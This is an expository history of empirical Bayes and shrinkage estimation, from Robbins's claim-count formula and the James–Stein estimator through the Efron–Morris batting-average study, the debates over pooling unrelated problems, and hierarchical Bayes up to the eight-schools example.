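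Zhang (2003), in *Compound Decision Theory and Empirical Bayes Methods*, explains mathematically why data from unrelated problems can improve the estimate in each. If a statistician applies one fixed rule to every case, its average error equals the error a Bayesian would expect in a single case under a prior that gives equal weight to each of the actual unknown values. The best fixed rule is therefore the Bayes rule for that prior. The prior depends only on the unknown values themselves, so it is defined even if no random process produced them.

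The statistician must estimate this prior from the same readings that the rule will classify, which Robbins described as trying to "lift ourselves by our own bootstraps". He showed that the method works in the example with −1 and +1, but for compound problems in general he had only a heuristic argument, as he and James Hannan noted in *Asymptotic Solutions of the Compound Decision Problem for Two Completely Specified Distributions* (1955).

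### Unknowns from one distribution

In 1956 Robbins added the assumption, described in the first section, that each unknown λ comes independently from one fixed distribution G that nobody knows. The method's target is therefore the answer that Bayes' rule would give to someone who knew G.

If the experimenter eventually learns the true λ of every past case, as Barnard's factory did, it is easy to estimate G from those values. Usually, the experimenter has only the past observations, each of which gives a noisy indication of its own λ. Robbins asked whether these are enough to estimate G, or at least the posterior mean of λ, which is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error.

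For counts, the answer is surprisingly simple. Suppose the number of claims that a driver makes in a year has a Poisson distribution, the standard model for the number of independent events that occur at a constant average rate. A driver with rate λ then makes x claims with probability

p(x | λ) = e^(−λ) λˣ / x!

Let f(x) be the marginal probability of x claims, which is p(x | λ) averaged over G. It is the share of all drivers who can be expected to make x claims. By Bayes' rule, the posterior mean for a driver with x claims is

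E(λ | x) = ∫ λ p(x | λ) dG(λ) / f(x)

The numerator appears to require knowledge of G. But multiplying the Poisson probability by λ raises the power of λ by one, and the result is itself a multiple of a Poisson probability:

λ p(x | λ) = e^(−λ) λˣ⁺¹ / x! = (x + 1) p(x + 1 | λ)

Averaging both sides over G turns the numerator into (x + 1) f(x + 1), so

E(λ | x) = (x + 1) f(x + 1) / f(x)

G no longer appears in the formula. It affects the answer only through f, which the statistician can estimate by counting how many drivers made each number of claims. Good and Turing's estimate for unseen species follows from the same identity with x = 0. Robbins found similar formulas for other distributions, including one for normally distributed readings that he credited to M. C. K. Tweedie.

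### The insurer's 9,461 drivers

For the car insurer's customers in the first section, Robbins's formula with x = 0 divides the number of drivers with one claim by the number with none. A driver with no claims this year is expected to have 1,317/7,840 = 0.168 claims next year.

The number of drivers with one claim this year provides the forecast of next year's claims from drivers with none. A driver with rate λ has probability e^(−λ) of making no claim this year and is expected to make λ claims next year. The product, λe^(−λ), is the driver's expected contribution to next year's claims from the claim-free group. It is also the probability that the driver makes exactly one claim this year. Summed over all drivers, the claims expected next year from the claim-free group therefore equal the expected number of drivers with exactly one claim this year. The observed number of such drivers is 1,317,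 which serves as the forecast. As Zhang points out, this forecast is right on average even if the rates are fixed numbers that come from no distribution, provided that driving conditions do not change.

The table gives the results for each number of claims. The last column uses a gamma prior, which Efron and Hastie fitted to all the counts by maximising the marginal likelihood.

| Claims this year | Drivers | Expected claims next year, Robbins's formula | Expected claims next year, gamma prior |
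|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,840 | 0.168 | 0.164 |
| 1 | 1,317 | 0.363 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 239 | 0.527 | 0.633 |
| 3 | 42 | 1.33 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 14 | 1.43 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 4 | 6.00 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.75 | 1.57 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1.80 |

The formula works well in the top rows. Its estimate for drivers with no claims, 0.168, has a standard error of about 0.005 and is far more sensible than the rate of zero that a driver's own record would suggest. The average for all drivers is 0.214, so a year without claims lowers the forecast by about a fifth. One claim raises it to 0.363, well short of 1, because most of these drivers were just unlucky.

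In the lower rows, the formula depends on ratios of very small counts. Drivers with five claims get a forecast of 6 × 4/4 = 6.00. If one of the four drivers with six claims had made five instead, the forecast would drop to 6 × 3/5 = 3.60. The driver with seven claims gets a forecast of zero because nobody made eight. Under any prior G, the posterior mean never falls as the count rises, but these estimates fall from 6.00 to 1.75 to 0. No single prior could produce them all, so an insurer who used every row would only be approximating Bayes' rule.

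With a gamma prior the forecasts lie on a straight line. The fitted values imply

E(λ | x) = 0.234x + 0.766 × 0.214

This has the same form as the normal example in the first section, with a shrinking coefficient B of about 0.77 and the overall average as the prior mean. Every driver's count helps to estimate the two hyperparameters, so a handful of unusual drivers cannot distort their own forecasts much. However, the insurer has to assume that the rates roughly follow a gamma distribution. The data do not settle whether they do, since the two methods' estimates for drivers with one claim differ by 0.035, and the standard error of Robbins's estimate is about 0.026.

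If the gamma prior is right, using each driver's own count as the estimate of that driver's rate gives an average squared error of 0.214. Using the overall average for everyone gives 0.066, and using the posterior mean gives 0.050. Most of the improvement comes from replacing the individual count with the overall average, and the rest comes from combining the two. Robbins gave an example with a larger improvement. If the rates have a gamma distribution with mean 10 and variance 1, the posterior mean has one eleventh of the raw count's average squared error.

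### What Robbins proved

Robbins proved in 1956 that, for any fixed count x and any G, the formula's estimate approaches the posterior mean that someone who knew G would calculate, with probability 1 as cases accumulate. This follows because the share of cases with count x approaches f(x).

Robbins hoped that the risk, meaning the expected squared error over all cases, would also approach the risk of someone who knew G. Statisticians call a method with this property asymptotically optimal. He stated this as a conjecture but explicitly left open whether it held for his formula and whether a better formula existed. In 1957 one of his doctoral students proved results of this kind for a wide class of problems, provided that certain moments (averages of powers of the unknown quantities) are finite.

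Neither result shows how many cases are enough. If the gamma forecasts in the table are close to the truth, Robbins's figure of 6.00 for the four drivers with five claims adds nearly a fifth to the total squared error for all 9,461 drivers. Having a hundred times as many customers would move the point where the formula becomes unreliable only about three claims further down the table.

For binomial data, Robbins's method has a limit that extra cases cannot remove. If each case consists of r trials, his formula requires the frequency of x + 1 successes in r + 1 trials, which nobody has observed. Gini could use what amounts to the same formula because the Saxon records included families with seven children as well as families with six. For data without such records, Robbins set aside one trial in each case. As the number of cases grows, the estimate then approaches the best that someone who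 knew G could do with r − 1 trials. Setting aside a trial loses little accuracy when r is large, but a lot when r is 2 or 3.

Robbins also wanted a way to estimate G itself, because other decisions depend on more than the posterior mean. He proposed choosing the G whose predicted distribution of observations is closest to the observed one, but said the problem did not yet have a satisfactory solution.

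### Why frequentists welcomed this prior

For most of his career, Neyman had accepted a prior only when the problem itself supplied one. For instance, if a hybrid pea plant fertilises itself, Mendel's laws imply that an offspring showing the dominant trait is pure-bred with probability 1/3 and hybrid with probability 2/3. Most practical problems supply no such prior, and for those Neyman judged methods by how often they lead to errors, whatever the value of the unknown.

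Others complained that this ignored past experience. In 1947 a group of Italian statisticians led by Gini protested at an international meeting in Washington that the "Anglo-Saxon School" neglected prior probabilities. Neyman thought the complaint reasonable but saw no solution until Robbins's work, which he called a breakthrough.

His example is a doctor who works at two clinics with different kinds of patient. One patient at each clinic has a count of 5 on a diagnostic test, so the usual estimate of the underlying rate is 5 for both. The first clinic's records contain 100 patients with a count of 5 and 200 with a count of 6, so Robbins's formula gives 6 × 200/100 = 12. At the second clinic the numbers are 1,000 and 500, and the formula gives 3. A doctor with years of experience at both clinics would make a similar adjustment without thinking about it. Robbins had found a systematic way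 to do it, and Neyman wanted elementary courses to teach Robbins's formulas.

Neyman could accept this prior because it describes how often each rate occurs among the clinic's patients. The estimates therefore have a long-run error rate, which he could compare with those of other methods. He called priors that people adopt for lack of a real one "dogmatic", including those derived from axioms about rational belief. Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist, and Jerome Cornfield, an American statistician, had each proposed a system of such priors, and the two systems sometimes disagreed. Neyman would have asked which produced fewer errors. Without that test, he wrote, the choice between them depended on which author was more persuasive. But the test requires a series of similar cases in which to count errors, so it could not settle a disagreement about a question that arises only once.

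Robbins accepted this limit in 1964, writing that not every decision belongs to a sequence of similar ones, but that where one does, his approach has an advantage over any personal or conventional prior "not subject to change with experience". This is a fair criticism of someone who fixes G in advance, but not of a Bayesian who puts a hyperprior on G and learns about it from each case, like the agent with the two batches of coins. Lindley later retorted that empirical Bayesians were hardly Bayesian at all.

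Assuming that the unknowns come from one distribution is also a judgement, and Neyman conceded that deciding when to make it was "a subjective matter". He was willing to make it for a clinic with a steady clientele, and for galaxies, which may belong to pairs or larger groups through some common physical process. He was unwilling to make it for batches of shoes from San Francisco and New York, or for chemical compounds in a search for cancer drugs, and recommended Robbins's compound method of 1951 for these cases.

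## Stein's estimator and which cases belong together, 1956 to 1977

Robbins's compound method of 1951 reduced the total number of mistakes over a long series of unrelated cases. In 1956 Charles Stein, a statistician at Stanford, proved a similar result for as few as three cases. He used no prior, and his result challenged the common practice of estimating each unknown by the average of its own measurements.

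### Three or more averages

Suppose a statistician has one reading xᵢ of each of k unknowns θᵢ, with independent normal errors of known variance V. If the statistician estimates each θᵢ by its own reading xᵢ, the expected total squared error is kV.

For a single unknown, no other rule does at least as well for every possible value of θ and better for some. Statisticians call such a rule admissible. Admissibility is a weak virtue, because a rule that ignores the data and always answers 5 has it too: nothing else does as well when θ happens to be 5. But it seemed the least one could ask of the average, and Stein proved that with three or more unknowns the separate averages lack it. In 1961 he and his student Willard James published a formula that beats them:

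estimate of θᵢ = M + (1 − (k − 2)V/S) × (xᵢ − M), where S = Σ(xᵢ − M)²

M can be any number the statistician fixes in advance. Whatever the true values of the θs, the expected total squared error of these estimates is below kV.

The gain depends on how close M is to the true values. With ten unknowns and V = 1, the readings themselves have an expected total squared error of 10. The James–Stein estimates reduce this to 2 if every θ equals M, to at most about 6.4 if every θ is 1 away from M, and to about 9.94 if every θ is 10 away. A bad guess for M never raises the expected total above 10, though it may barely lower it.

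The proof in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* turns on one step. The expected error of an estimate involves its covariance with the reading, which seems to require knowledge of θ. For normal errors, integration by parts replaces this covariance with the average rate at which the estimate changes when the reading changes, and the statistician can calculate that rate from the readings alone. If V = 1 and a constant c takes the place of k − 2 in the formula, the expected total squared error works out as

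k + (c² − 2c(k − 2)) × E(1/S)

The bracket is negative for any c between 0 and 2(k − 2), and lowest when c = k − 2. Shrinking by this formula with c in that range therefore always helps when there are three or more unknowns, but it never helps with two, because the bracket is then c².

### The same formula from an estimated prior

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, derived the formula differently. They assumed the θs come from a normal prior with mean M and unknown variance A. Someone who knew A would move each reading a fraction B = V/(V + A) of the way towards M, where B is the shrinking coefficient from the first section.

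The statistician can estimate B from the spread of the readings, whose variance is V + A. S, the sum of their squared distances from M, is V + A times a chi-square variable with k degrees of freedom (the sum of k squared standard normal variables). The average of S is k(V + A), which suggests estimating B by kV/S. This estimate is too high on average, because an occasional very small S makes it very large. The average of 1/χ² with k degrees of freedom is 1/(k − 2), so with ten cases kV/S overestimates B by a quarter on average. Replacing k by k − 2 removes the bias, and putting (k − 2)V/S in place of B gives exactly the James–Stein formula. With one or two cases the average of 1/χ² is infinite, so no such correction exists.

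Estimating A adds little to the expected error. With ten cases and A = V = 1, the expected total squared error is 10 for the readings, 5 for Bayes estimates made with A known, and 6 for the James–Stein estimates. The statistician in the first section, who tuned A to a single reading, had no comparable result to rely on.

In 1962 Lindley suggested shrinking towards the average of the readings instead of a number fixed in advance. Because this average is itself estimated from the readings, the constant becomes k − 3 and the guarantee needs at least four unknowns. Another refinement caps the estimate of B at 1. When the readings lie very close together, (k − 2)V/S exceeds 1 and the original formula pushes each estimate past M to the other side, which makes no sense under any prior. The capped version does better than the original for all values of the θs, so the James–Stein estimator is itself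 inadmissible.

The derivation explains why shrinkage works if the θs have a normal distribution, but Stein's theorem holds without that assumption. Stigler (1990) looked for an explanation in Francis Galton's nineteenth-century regression analysis. On a graph with readings on one axis and true values on the other, using each reading as its own estimate amounts to drawing a line at 45 degrees, which is the right line for predicting readings from true values. The statistician must instead predict true values from readings, and the best line for that is flatter, since a very high reading is usually partly due to luck. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, add that with only two cases both lines pass through both points, so they coincide and neither gives better estimates.

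### Eighteen batters

Few people used Stein's estimator at first. The prominent American statistician John Tukey told a meeting in 1972 that it would reduce error by no more than ten per cent in practice. Efron and Morris wanted to test it on real data with a known answer, and they chose baseball. A player's batting average is hits divided by official attempts, called at-bats. Averages early in the season are noisy, and predictions made from them can be checked against the rest of the season.

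Morris told Albert in *Interview with Carl Morris* how he and Efron chose the players. The formula requires equal variances, and therefore equal numbers of at-bats. It also seemed a fairer test to include one player who was very different from the others. Roberto Clemente, an outstanding hitter, had 45 at-bats by late April 1970, so Morris and Efron searched microfilms of the *New York Times* for everyone else with 45 and found 17 more players.

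They transformed the averages to a scale on which each has a variance of about 1. The estimate of B was 0.79, so each prediction moved about four fifths of the way from the player's own average to the overall average of 0.265. In predicting the rest of the season, the players' own averages had a total squared error of 17.56, and the shrunken averages had 5.01. Shrinkage gave the better prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

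The table shows seven of them. The last column uses a rule that limits how far an estimate can move.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Rest of season | James–Stein | Limited shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 0.400 | 0.346 | 0.290 | 0.351 |
| F. Robinson | 0.378 | 0.298 | 0.286 | 0.329 |
| F. Howard | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.281 | 0.308 |
| Johnstone | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.277 | 0.287 |
| Scott | 0.222 | 0.303 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
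| Munson | 0.178 | 0.316 | 0.244 | 0.218 |
| Alvis | 0.156 | 0.200 | 0.239 | 0.194 |

The test refutes Tukey's figure for these players, but a cruder method would have achieved most of the gain. Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, calculate the mean squared error on the ordinary scale of batting averages as 0.00418 for the players' own averages, 0.00120 for the James–Stein predictions and 0.00135 for predicting 0.265 for everybody. The last method ignores individual records, yet it would have achieved 95 per cent of the improvement. The James–Stein formula's contribution was a way to determine from the data that these records deserved so little weight.

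### The Clemente problem

Stein's guarantee covers the total error, not the error in each case. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* illustrates this with a simulation of ten unknowns, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth equal to 4. Over 1,000 repetitions, shrinking towards 0 lowered the average total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13. The error fell for each of the first nine but rose from 1.08 to 2.04 for the tenth. With k unknowns, the expected squared error for one of them can, in the worst case, be about k/4 times the error from using its own reading as the estimate.

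Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, calls this the Clemente problem. Baseball fans knew from earlier seasons that Clemente was exceptional, but the formula pulled his estimate towards those of 17 less talented players, from 0.400 to 0.290. He hit 0.346 for the rest of the season. His own average was too high by 0.054 and the shrunken estimate was too low by 0.056, so shrinkage made the error only slightly larger. The complaint is that someone with ordinary knowledge of baseball could have made a better estimate than either, and would not have judged the 18 players exchangeable in de Finetti's sense.

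Efron and Morris devised limited translation estimators, which follow the James–Stein estimate but never move more than a fixed distance from the player's own reading. In the table's last column the limit is 0.68 standard errors, which leaves Clemente at 0.351. This limit cuts the largest expected squared error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52, compared with 1 for the player's own reading, and keeps 80 per cent of the expected savings. A looser limit of about one standard error puts Clemente at 0.334 and loses only about 10 per cent of the savings.

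Those are expected losses. In the actual season, the looser limit did better than full shrinkage, with a total squared error of about 4.5 against 5.0, and the tighter one did worse, with 5.8. Both limits increased the largest single error, which was for Thurman Munson. He hit 0.178 in his first 45 at-bats and 0.316 afterward, and the limits kept his estimate closer to his poor start, just as they kept Clemente's closer to his good one. A limit on shrinkage preserves more of every unusual early average, and the statistician cannot tell from 45 at-bats which of them belong to unusual players.

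Pericchi and Perez change the prior instead of adding a limit. With a normal prior, every reading moves towards the group by the same fraction of its distance, so the most extreme reading moves furthest. A Cauchy prior, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails, treats exceptional players as less unlikely, so readings far from the group move by a smaller fraction. A double exponential prior, with moderately heavy tails, gives estimates much like those of Efron and Morris's limited rule. With a Cauchy prior whose centre and scale came from the same data, the prediction for Clemente was 0.314 and the mean squared error was 5 per cent lower than with the normal prior. Other heavy-tailed versions lowered it by up to 7 per cent. These differences are small and come from only 18 players, whose results statisticians had known for decades. Two standard measures of how well a model predicts slightly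 favoured the normal prior.

### Unequal records and the 2005 season

Equal variances, like equal numbers of at-bats, are rare. Efron and Morris extended the method to a survey of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The variances differed because the sample sizes did, so each city had its own B. Each city's rate was expressed as its fractional difference from the rate predicted by the city's age distribution. The highest measured value was 0.293, with a standard error of 0.304. The estimate for that city fell to 0.035, which moved it from first place to twelfth. The next city, at 0.214 with a standard error of only 0.039, had an estimate of 0.192 and moved to first. Nobody could check these estimates against the true rates.

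*In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages* (Brown, 2008) tested prediction methods on the 2005 season. It predicted batting averages in the last three months for 567 players who had more than ten at-bats in the first three. Using each player's own average was again the worst method, worse than predicting the overall mean for everybody. The best shrinkage method had a total squared error about 40 per cent below that of the overall mean.

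However, not every kind of shrinkage worked well. The worst was a slight variant of the method that Efron and Morris had used for the cities. Brown attributes this to an assumption in its derivation that a player's ability is independent of his number of at-bats, which determines the variance of the reading. In baseball the two are related, because managers give good hitters more at-bats and pitchers bat both seldom and badly.

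The pitchers also account for much of the 40 per cent. In the first half of the season they averaged 0.153 and the other players 0.255, so one bell curve fitted the mixture poorly. A method descended from Robbins's, which assumes no particular shape for the prior, did especially well on the full set because it partly detected the low group and did not pull it strongly towards the rest. When Brown separated the two groups, predicting each group's mean was much more accurate than predicting the overall mean, and the better shrinkage methods were only about as accurate as the group means. The group mean was the best prediction with one month of data, but with five months some shrinkage methods were noticeably better than both the group mean and the players' own averages.

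A statistician who knew nothing about baseball would have pooled all the players and still reduced the total error. Knowing that pitchers are hired for their pitching rather than their batting helped about as much as using the best formula.

### Foreign cars in Chicago

Stein's theorem does not require the unknowns to be related. Efron and Morris illustrated this in *Stein's Paradox in Statistics*, a 1977 Scientific American article, by adding the proportion of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batters as a nineteenth unknown. The guarantee still holds for the total expected error across all 19.

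Vassend and colleagues point out that the answer then depends on an arbitrary choice of words. Suppose 18 of a sample of 45 cars are foreign, the same figures as Clemente's hits. Repeating the 1975 calculation with all 19 cases gives a B of 0.71 and an estimate that 31 per cent of Chicago's cars are foreign. If the statistician counts domestic cars instead, the count is 27 out of 45, B falls to 0.40, and the estimate is that 47 per cent are domestic. The two estimates add up to 78 per cent, when they should add up to 100.

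The choice between counting foreign and domestic cars also affects the batters' estimates. A share of 60 per cent is far from any batting average, so it raises S. The formula treats a larger S as a sign that the unknowns differ widely, and it shrinks all the estimates less. Clemente's estimate is 0.306 if the statistician counts foreign cars and 0.350 with domestic ones. The total squared error for the 18 batters is 5.3 with foreign cars and 8.3 with domestic ones, compared with 5.0 without the cars. Both are far below the 17.56 of the raw averages, as the theorem would lead one to expect, but nobody would want a prediction about Clemente to depend on which cars are counted.

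When Stein presented the work in 1962, George Barnard asked why, if combining problems helps, statisticians should not lump all estimation problems together into "one grand melee". Efron and Morris opened a 1973 paper with this question. The paper is about what to do with two sets of unknowns that may or may not be related.

Suppose there are two sets of ten unknowns, with V = 1 and M = 0, so that the raw readings have a total expected squared error of 20. If the unknowns in both sets have a variance of 1, estimating B separately for each set reduces the total to 12, and estimating it once for all twenty reduces it to 11. Pooling does slightly better because it estimates one number instead of two. If the unknowns in one set are all 0 and those in the other have a variance of 9, separate estimation gives 11.2 and pooling gives 16.5, because the pooled rule shrinks the first set too little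 and the second too much. Pooling still beats the raw readings, as Stein's theorem requires, but it loses more than half of the improvement available. Efron and Morris proposed a family of compromises between one estimate and two, Bayesian in form, and expected them to be better than either extreme in most cases.

Their 1975 paper also states the James–Stein formula with a separate guess for each unknown, which can remove the oddity about the cars. A statistician could shrink the batters towards 0.265 and the cars towards a guess about cars. Somebody who guesses that 30 per cent of the cars are foreign must also guess that 70 per cent are domestic, so the distance between the observed share and the guess is the same whether the cars are counted as foreign or domestic, and the estimates agree. The cases then share only B, which measures how far the guesses are likely to be from the truth.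 Pooling the cases means judging that the guesses are about equally good, which is easier to defend for 18 batters than for batters and cars.

### Total error or each error

Vassend and colleagues accept that the theorem justifies pooling unrelated problems. They imagine a Ms Multi-Tasker, who wants the smallest total error over three problems, and a Mr One-at-a-Timer, who has the same evidence but cares about each problem for its own sake. They conclude that only Ms Multi-Tasker should shrink her estimates, so the best estimate depends on a person's goals as well as the evidence. They call this view holistic pragmatism.

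Vassend and colleagues argue that Stein's advice conflicts with treating a prior as a degree of belief. If a person regards two unknowns as independent, the expected total loss is the sum of two separate expected losses, and minimizing each one minimizes the sum. This person gains nothing by combining the problems, even if only the total matters. A Bayesian can choose a common prior that produces shrinkage, but that prior would express a belief that the unknowns are close together, which this person does not hold. Vassend and colleagues therefore think that Bayesians must either reject Stein's advice or treat some priors as useful tools rather than beliefs.

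The conflict is narrower than this suggests, because Stein's theorem shows only that the raw averages can be improved on. Somebody with an independent normal prior for each unknown, with a variance of 99 where V = 1, moves each reading one hundredth of the way towards its own prior mean. Estimates derived from such a prior are admissible, so no rule does better for every possible set of true values. The theorem counts only against a Bayesian whose prior is flat, spread evenly over an infinite range, so that the posterior mean is the raw reading. For that case, Vassend and colleagues reply that shrinkage and the raw averages have equal expected value under a flat prior, and that lower expected error at every true value is a reasonable way to break the tie. A subjectivist can answer that nobody holds a flat prior about batting averages or cars.

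Aris Spanos, an econometrician, rejects shrinkage because its estimates are biased (not right on average). Vassend and colleagues answer that a statistician with finite data may sensibly accept some bias to get estimates that vary less from sample to sample. They concede more to Michael Perlman and Sanjay Chaudhuri, who argue against shrinking unless prior information singles out a point to shrink towards. If the statistician picks the point at random from around the readings, the estimates vary more, and shrinkage can do worse than the raw averages.

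Shrinkage is easier to justify when the true values are close together, because the bias for each case is then smaller than the reduction in variance, and shrinkage is likely to improve every estimate as well as the total. In *Revisiting Stein's Paradox*, the condition that matters is how close the true values are relative to the sampling variance. Problems that look alike are therefore good candidates for pooling only because they often have similar values. Vassend and colleagues give the example of average heights in the countries of northern Europe, which anyone would expect to be similar before measuring anyone. For major-league batters, they advise shrinking the group's estimates but leaving out players already known to be exceptional. That would have excluded Clemente in April 1970 because of his earlier seasons, not his first 45 at-bats.

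## The Bayesian answer: a prior on the prior, 1965 to 1989

Neyman saw Robbins's method as the way to bring prior distributions into frequentist statistics. Lindley agreed that the method belonged to frequentist statistics. In 1969, in the printed discussion of a paper by the British statistician John Copas, he remarked that "there is no one less Bayesian than an empirical Bayesian". Morris quoted the line in 1983 and suggested that it fitted Robbins's methods, which leave the shape of the prior open, better than the parametric methods that he and Efron had developed, which assume a family of priors such as the normal. Morris (2008), commenting on a later paper by Efron, still thought that Lindley had mainly meant Robbins.

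Polson and colleagues open their 2026 paper with a harsher version of Lindley's remark, that the only thing worse than a frequentist is an empirical Bayesian. They write that Lindley "is reported to have said" this more than once, but they name no occasion, so the 1969 wording is the safer one to argue about. In that milder version, Lindley denied only that empirical Bayesians are Bayesian. He left open that they might be good frequentists, which is close to what he argued at length twelve years later.

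### What the plug-in answer leaves out

The remark comes without reasons, but Polson and colleagues give some. They say that empirical Bayesians use the data twice, treat the estimated prior as if it were known, and get an answer that depends on how they estimated it. Comparing the empirical Bayes calculation with the one a Bayesian would do instead helps show how much each complaint matters.

Let x stand for all the data, xᵢ for the data on case i, and η for the hyperparameters, such as the M and A of a normal prior. An empirical Bayesian finds an estimate η̂ and computes

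p(θᵢ | xᵢ, η̂)

This is the plug-in posterior. A Bayesian who does not know η gives it a hyperprior ρ(η), updates that with all the data, and computes

p(θᵢ | x) = ∫ p(θᵢ | xᵢ, η) p(η | x) dη

The Bayesian works out the posterior for case i under every possible prior and averages the results, giving most weight to the priors that the data support. Statisticians call this hierarchical Bayes. If all the weight goes to one prior, the result is the plug-in posterior.

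Case i's data appear in both factors under the integral, so hierarchical Bayes may seem open to the charge of double use as well. It is not, because of a cancellation. By Bayes' rule, the first factor equals p(xᵢ | θᵢ) π(θᵢ | η) / m(xᵢ | η), where π is the prior and m is the marginal likelihood of case i's data. The second factor is proportional to ρ(η) times the marginal likelihoods of all the cases, and one of these is m(xᵢ | η). The two copies cancel, which leaves

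p(θᵢ | x) ∝ p(xᵢ | θᵢ) × ∫ π(θᵢ | η) ρ(η) m(x₋ᵢ | η) dη

where x₋ᵢ stands for the data on all the other cases. The data on case i now appear once, in the likelihood, and the integral is a prior built from the hyperprior and the other cases. In the plug-in version nothing cancels, since η̂ has already moved towards xᵢ before Bayes' rule brings xᵢ in. A statistician could remove this fault by estimating the prior for each case from the other cases alone. With a thousand cases, that would hardly change anything.

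Treating the estimated prior as known does more damage. The variance of the hierarchical posterior has two parts:

Var(θᵢ | x) = average over η of Var(θᵢ | xᵢ, η) + variance over η of E(θᵢ | xᵢ, η)

The second part arises because different priors give case i different posterior means, and nobody knows which prior is right. The plug-in posterior omits this part. It also replaces the average in the first part with the value at a single η, and that value may be far too small.

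The answer also depends on the estimator. For the 18 batters, Efron and Morris's 1975 estimate of B was 0.79, which put Clemente at 0.290. A modified estimator in Morris's 1983 paper gives 0.675 for the same players, which raises Clemente to 0.310. Polson and colleagues object that the inference should not change with the estimator when the likelihood is the same. A hierarchical Bayesian chooses a hyperprior instead of an estimator, and with few cases that choice can matter just as much.

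### From type II maximum likelihood to a hyperprior

I. J. Good was more sympathetic to empirical Bayes than Lindley was. In a 1965 monograph he treated estimating a prior as a shortcut to the hierarchical answer. He called maximising the marginal likelihood "type II maximum likelihood", since it estimates the hyperparameters in the way ordinary maximum likelihood estimates θ.

The posterior for η is proportional to m(x | η)ρ(η). If the hyperprior is roughly flat, the best-fitting η is close to the most probable one. If m also has a sharp peak, nearly all the weight in the hierarchical average falls near that peak, so the average and the plug-in agree. Savage's potato argument applies here one level up, with many cases in place of an accurate balance. The plug-in is safe with a thousand readings, which determine A precisely enough, but not with ten.

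On Good's reading, a Bayesian can accept empirical Bayes as an approximation to the full Bayesian calculation. Whoever uses it has to know what the full calculation would be and whether there are enough cases for the approximation to be close.

In December 1971 Lindley and his student Adrian Smith presented the full calculation to the Royal Statistical Society in *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model*, which started from exchangeability. Suppose a field trial compares several crop varieties, and the analyst would judge their true yields exchangeable however many there were. An extension of de Finetti's theorem then shows that the yields must behave, in the prior, like independent draws from one distribution whose parameters are uncertain. Robbins had assumed such a distribution as a fact about the world, whereas Lindley and Smith derived it, along with the hyperprior, from a judgement of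 symmetry. They stressed that the judgement can be wrong. If some of the varieties are controls, the analyst might treat the controls as exchangeable with one another, and do the same for the experimental varieties, but not treat the two groups as exchangeable together.

With normal distributions, known variances and a flat hyperprior on M, their estimate of each yield is a weighted average of the variety's own result and the overall mean, much like the estimates of Stein, Efron and Morris. They showed that this estimate would usually have a smaller squared error than the separate averages, but added "We do not take these justifications very seriously", because they preferred the method for its coherence.

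They reported a test all the same. Melvin Novick and three colleagues had predicted students' grades at 22 American colleges from four admission tests, fitting the equations to 1968 data and checking them against 1969 grades. With all the 1968 data, equations fitted separately to each college had a mean squared error of 0.5596, and equations that treated the colleges as exchangeable had 0.5502. With a random quarter of the data, the errors were 0.6208 and 0.5603, so pooling the colleges on a quarter of the data predicted grades almost as well as fitting them separately on all of it.

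The weak point was the variances, which are unknown in practice. Averaging over them led to integrals with no closed form, so Lindley and Smith replaced the variances with single estimates. The paper that established hierarchical Bayes thus used point estimates for some of its hyperparameters. Lindley and Smith admitted that this gave no information about the precision of the results.

Their way of estimating the variances was also worse than Good's. They looked for the values of the effects and the variances that jointly maximise the posterior density. With k effects, that density contains the factor

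A^(−k/2) × exp(−Σ(θᵢ − M)²/2A)

If every θᵢ equals M, the exponential is 1 and the factor grows without limit as A goes to zero. Under a vague prior for A, the density is therefore highest where there are no differences, whatever the data. Lindley and Smith noticed that vague priors made all their estimated effects zero, and avoided this by giving the variances informative priors. Leonard (2021), in a personal history of Bayesian statistics, calls the joint maximum a conceptual error. He notes that averaging over the effects first, as Good did, gives estimates of A that approach its true value as the number of groups grows. He adds that Efron and Morris found their own empirical Bayes estimates clearly more accurate than those of Lindley and Smith in a special case. He also recalls, while cautioning that his memory may be unreliable, that the college calculations avoided zero estimates only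 because somebody raised one of the constants in the prior. Lindley and Smith wrote that these constants hardly mattered with so much data.

In *Bayes Empirical Bayes* (1981), Lindley and John Deely argued that empirical Bayes procedures are "really non-Bayesian" classical methods that work well when there are many cases. Some of these procedures give the same answers as Bayes' rule under some prior, but for others no such prior exists. For example, Robbins's forecasts for the insurer fall as the number of claims rises from five to seven, which no single prior allows. A hyperprior does not allow it either, because a hierarchical forecast is an average of forecasts that never fall. Deely and Lindley instead proposed keeping the ensemble and putting a proper hyperprior on η, an approach that gave their paper its title.

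### Eight schools

Rubin's *Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments* (1981) supplied the example that statisticians have used ever since to compare the two approaches. Eight high schools in New Jersey had each run a randomized experiment on coaching for the SAT, an American college entrance test. According to notes on RDocumentation, a site of manuals for the statistical language R, the test's designers meant it to resist short-term coaching, yet every school thought its programme had been very successful. There was no reason beforehand to expect any programme to work better than another, so exchangeability is a fair assumption.

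The estimated effects range from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors from 9 to 18. Eight points equal about one more correct answer. The weighted average of the effects is 7.7 points, with a standard error of 4.1.

If the eight programmes were equally effective, the squared distances of their estimates from the average, each measured in standard errors, would add up to about 7, but they add up to 4.7. The estimates are closer together than one would expect from measurement error alone, so the marginal likelihood is highest at a between-school variance of zero. The plug-in posterior then gives every school an effect of 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of zero if the average is also treated as known. Allowing for the error in the average raises the standard deviation to 4.1, still much smaller than the standard error of any school's own experiment.

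The estimates for all eight schools depend on whether the centre of the prior is fixed or estimated. The software paper *ebnm* (2021) fitted the same data both ways. When the centre was fixed at zero, the best-fitting prior put all its probability on zero, which implies that coaching had no effect in any school. When the software estimated the centre, the prior put all its probability on the average effect, so every school received that same estimate. The second fit had a marginal likelihood about six times higher, which the paper describes as modest support, at best, for an average effect different from zero.

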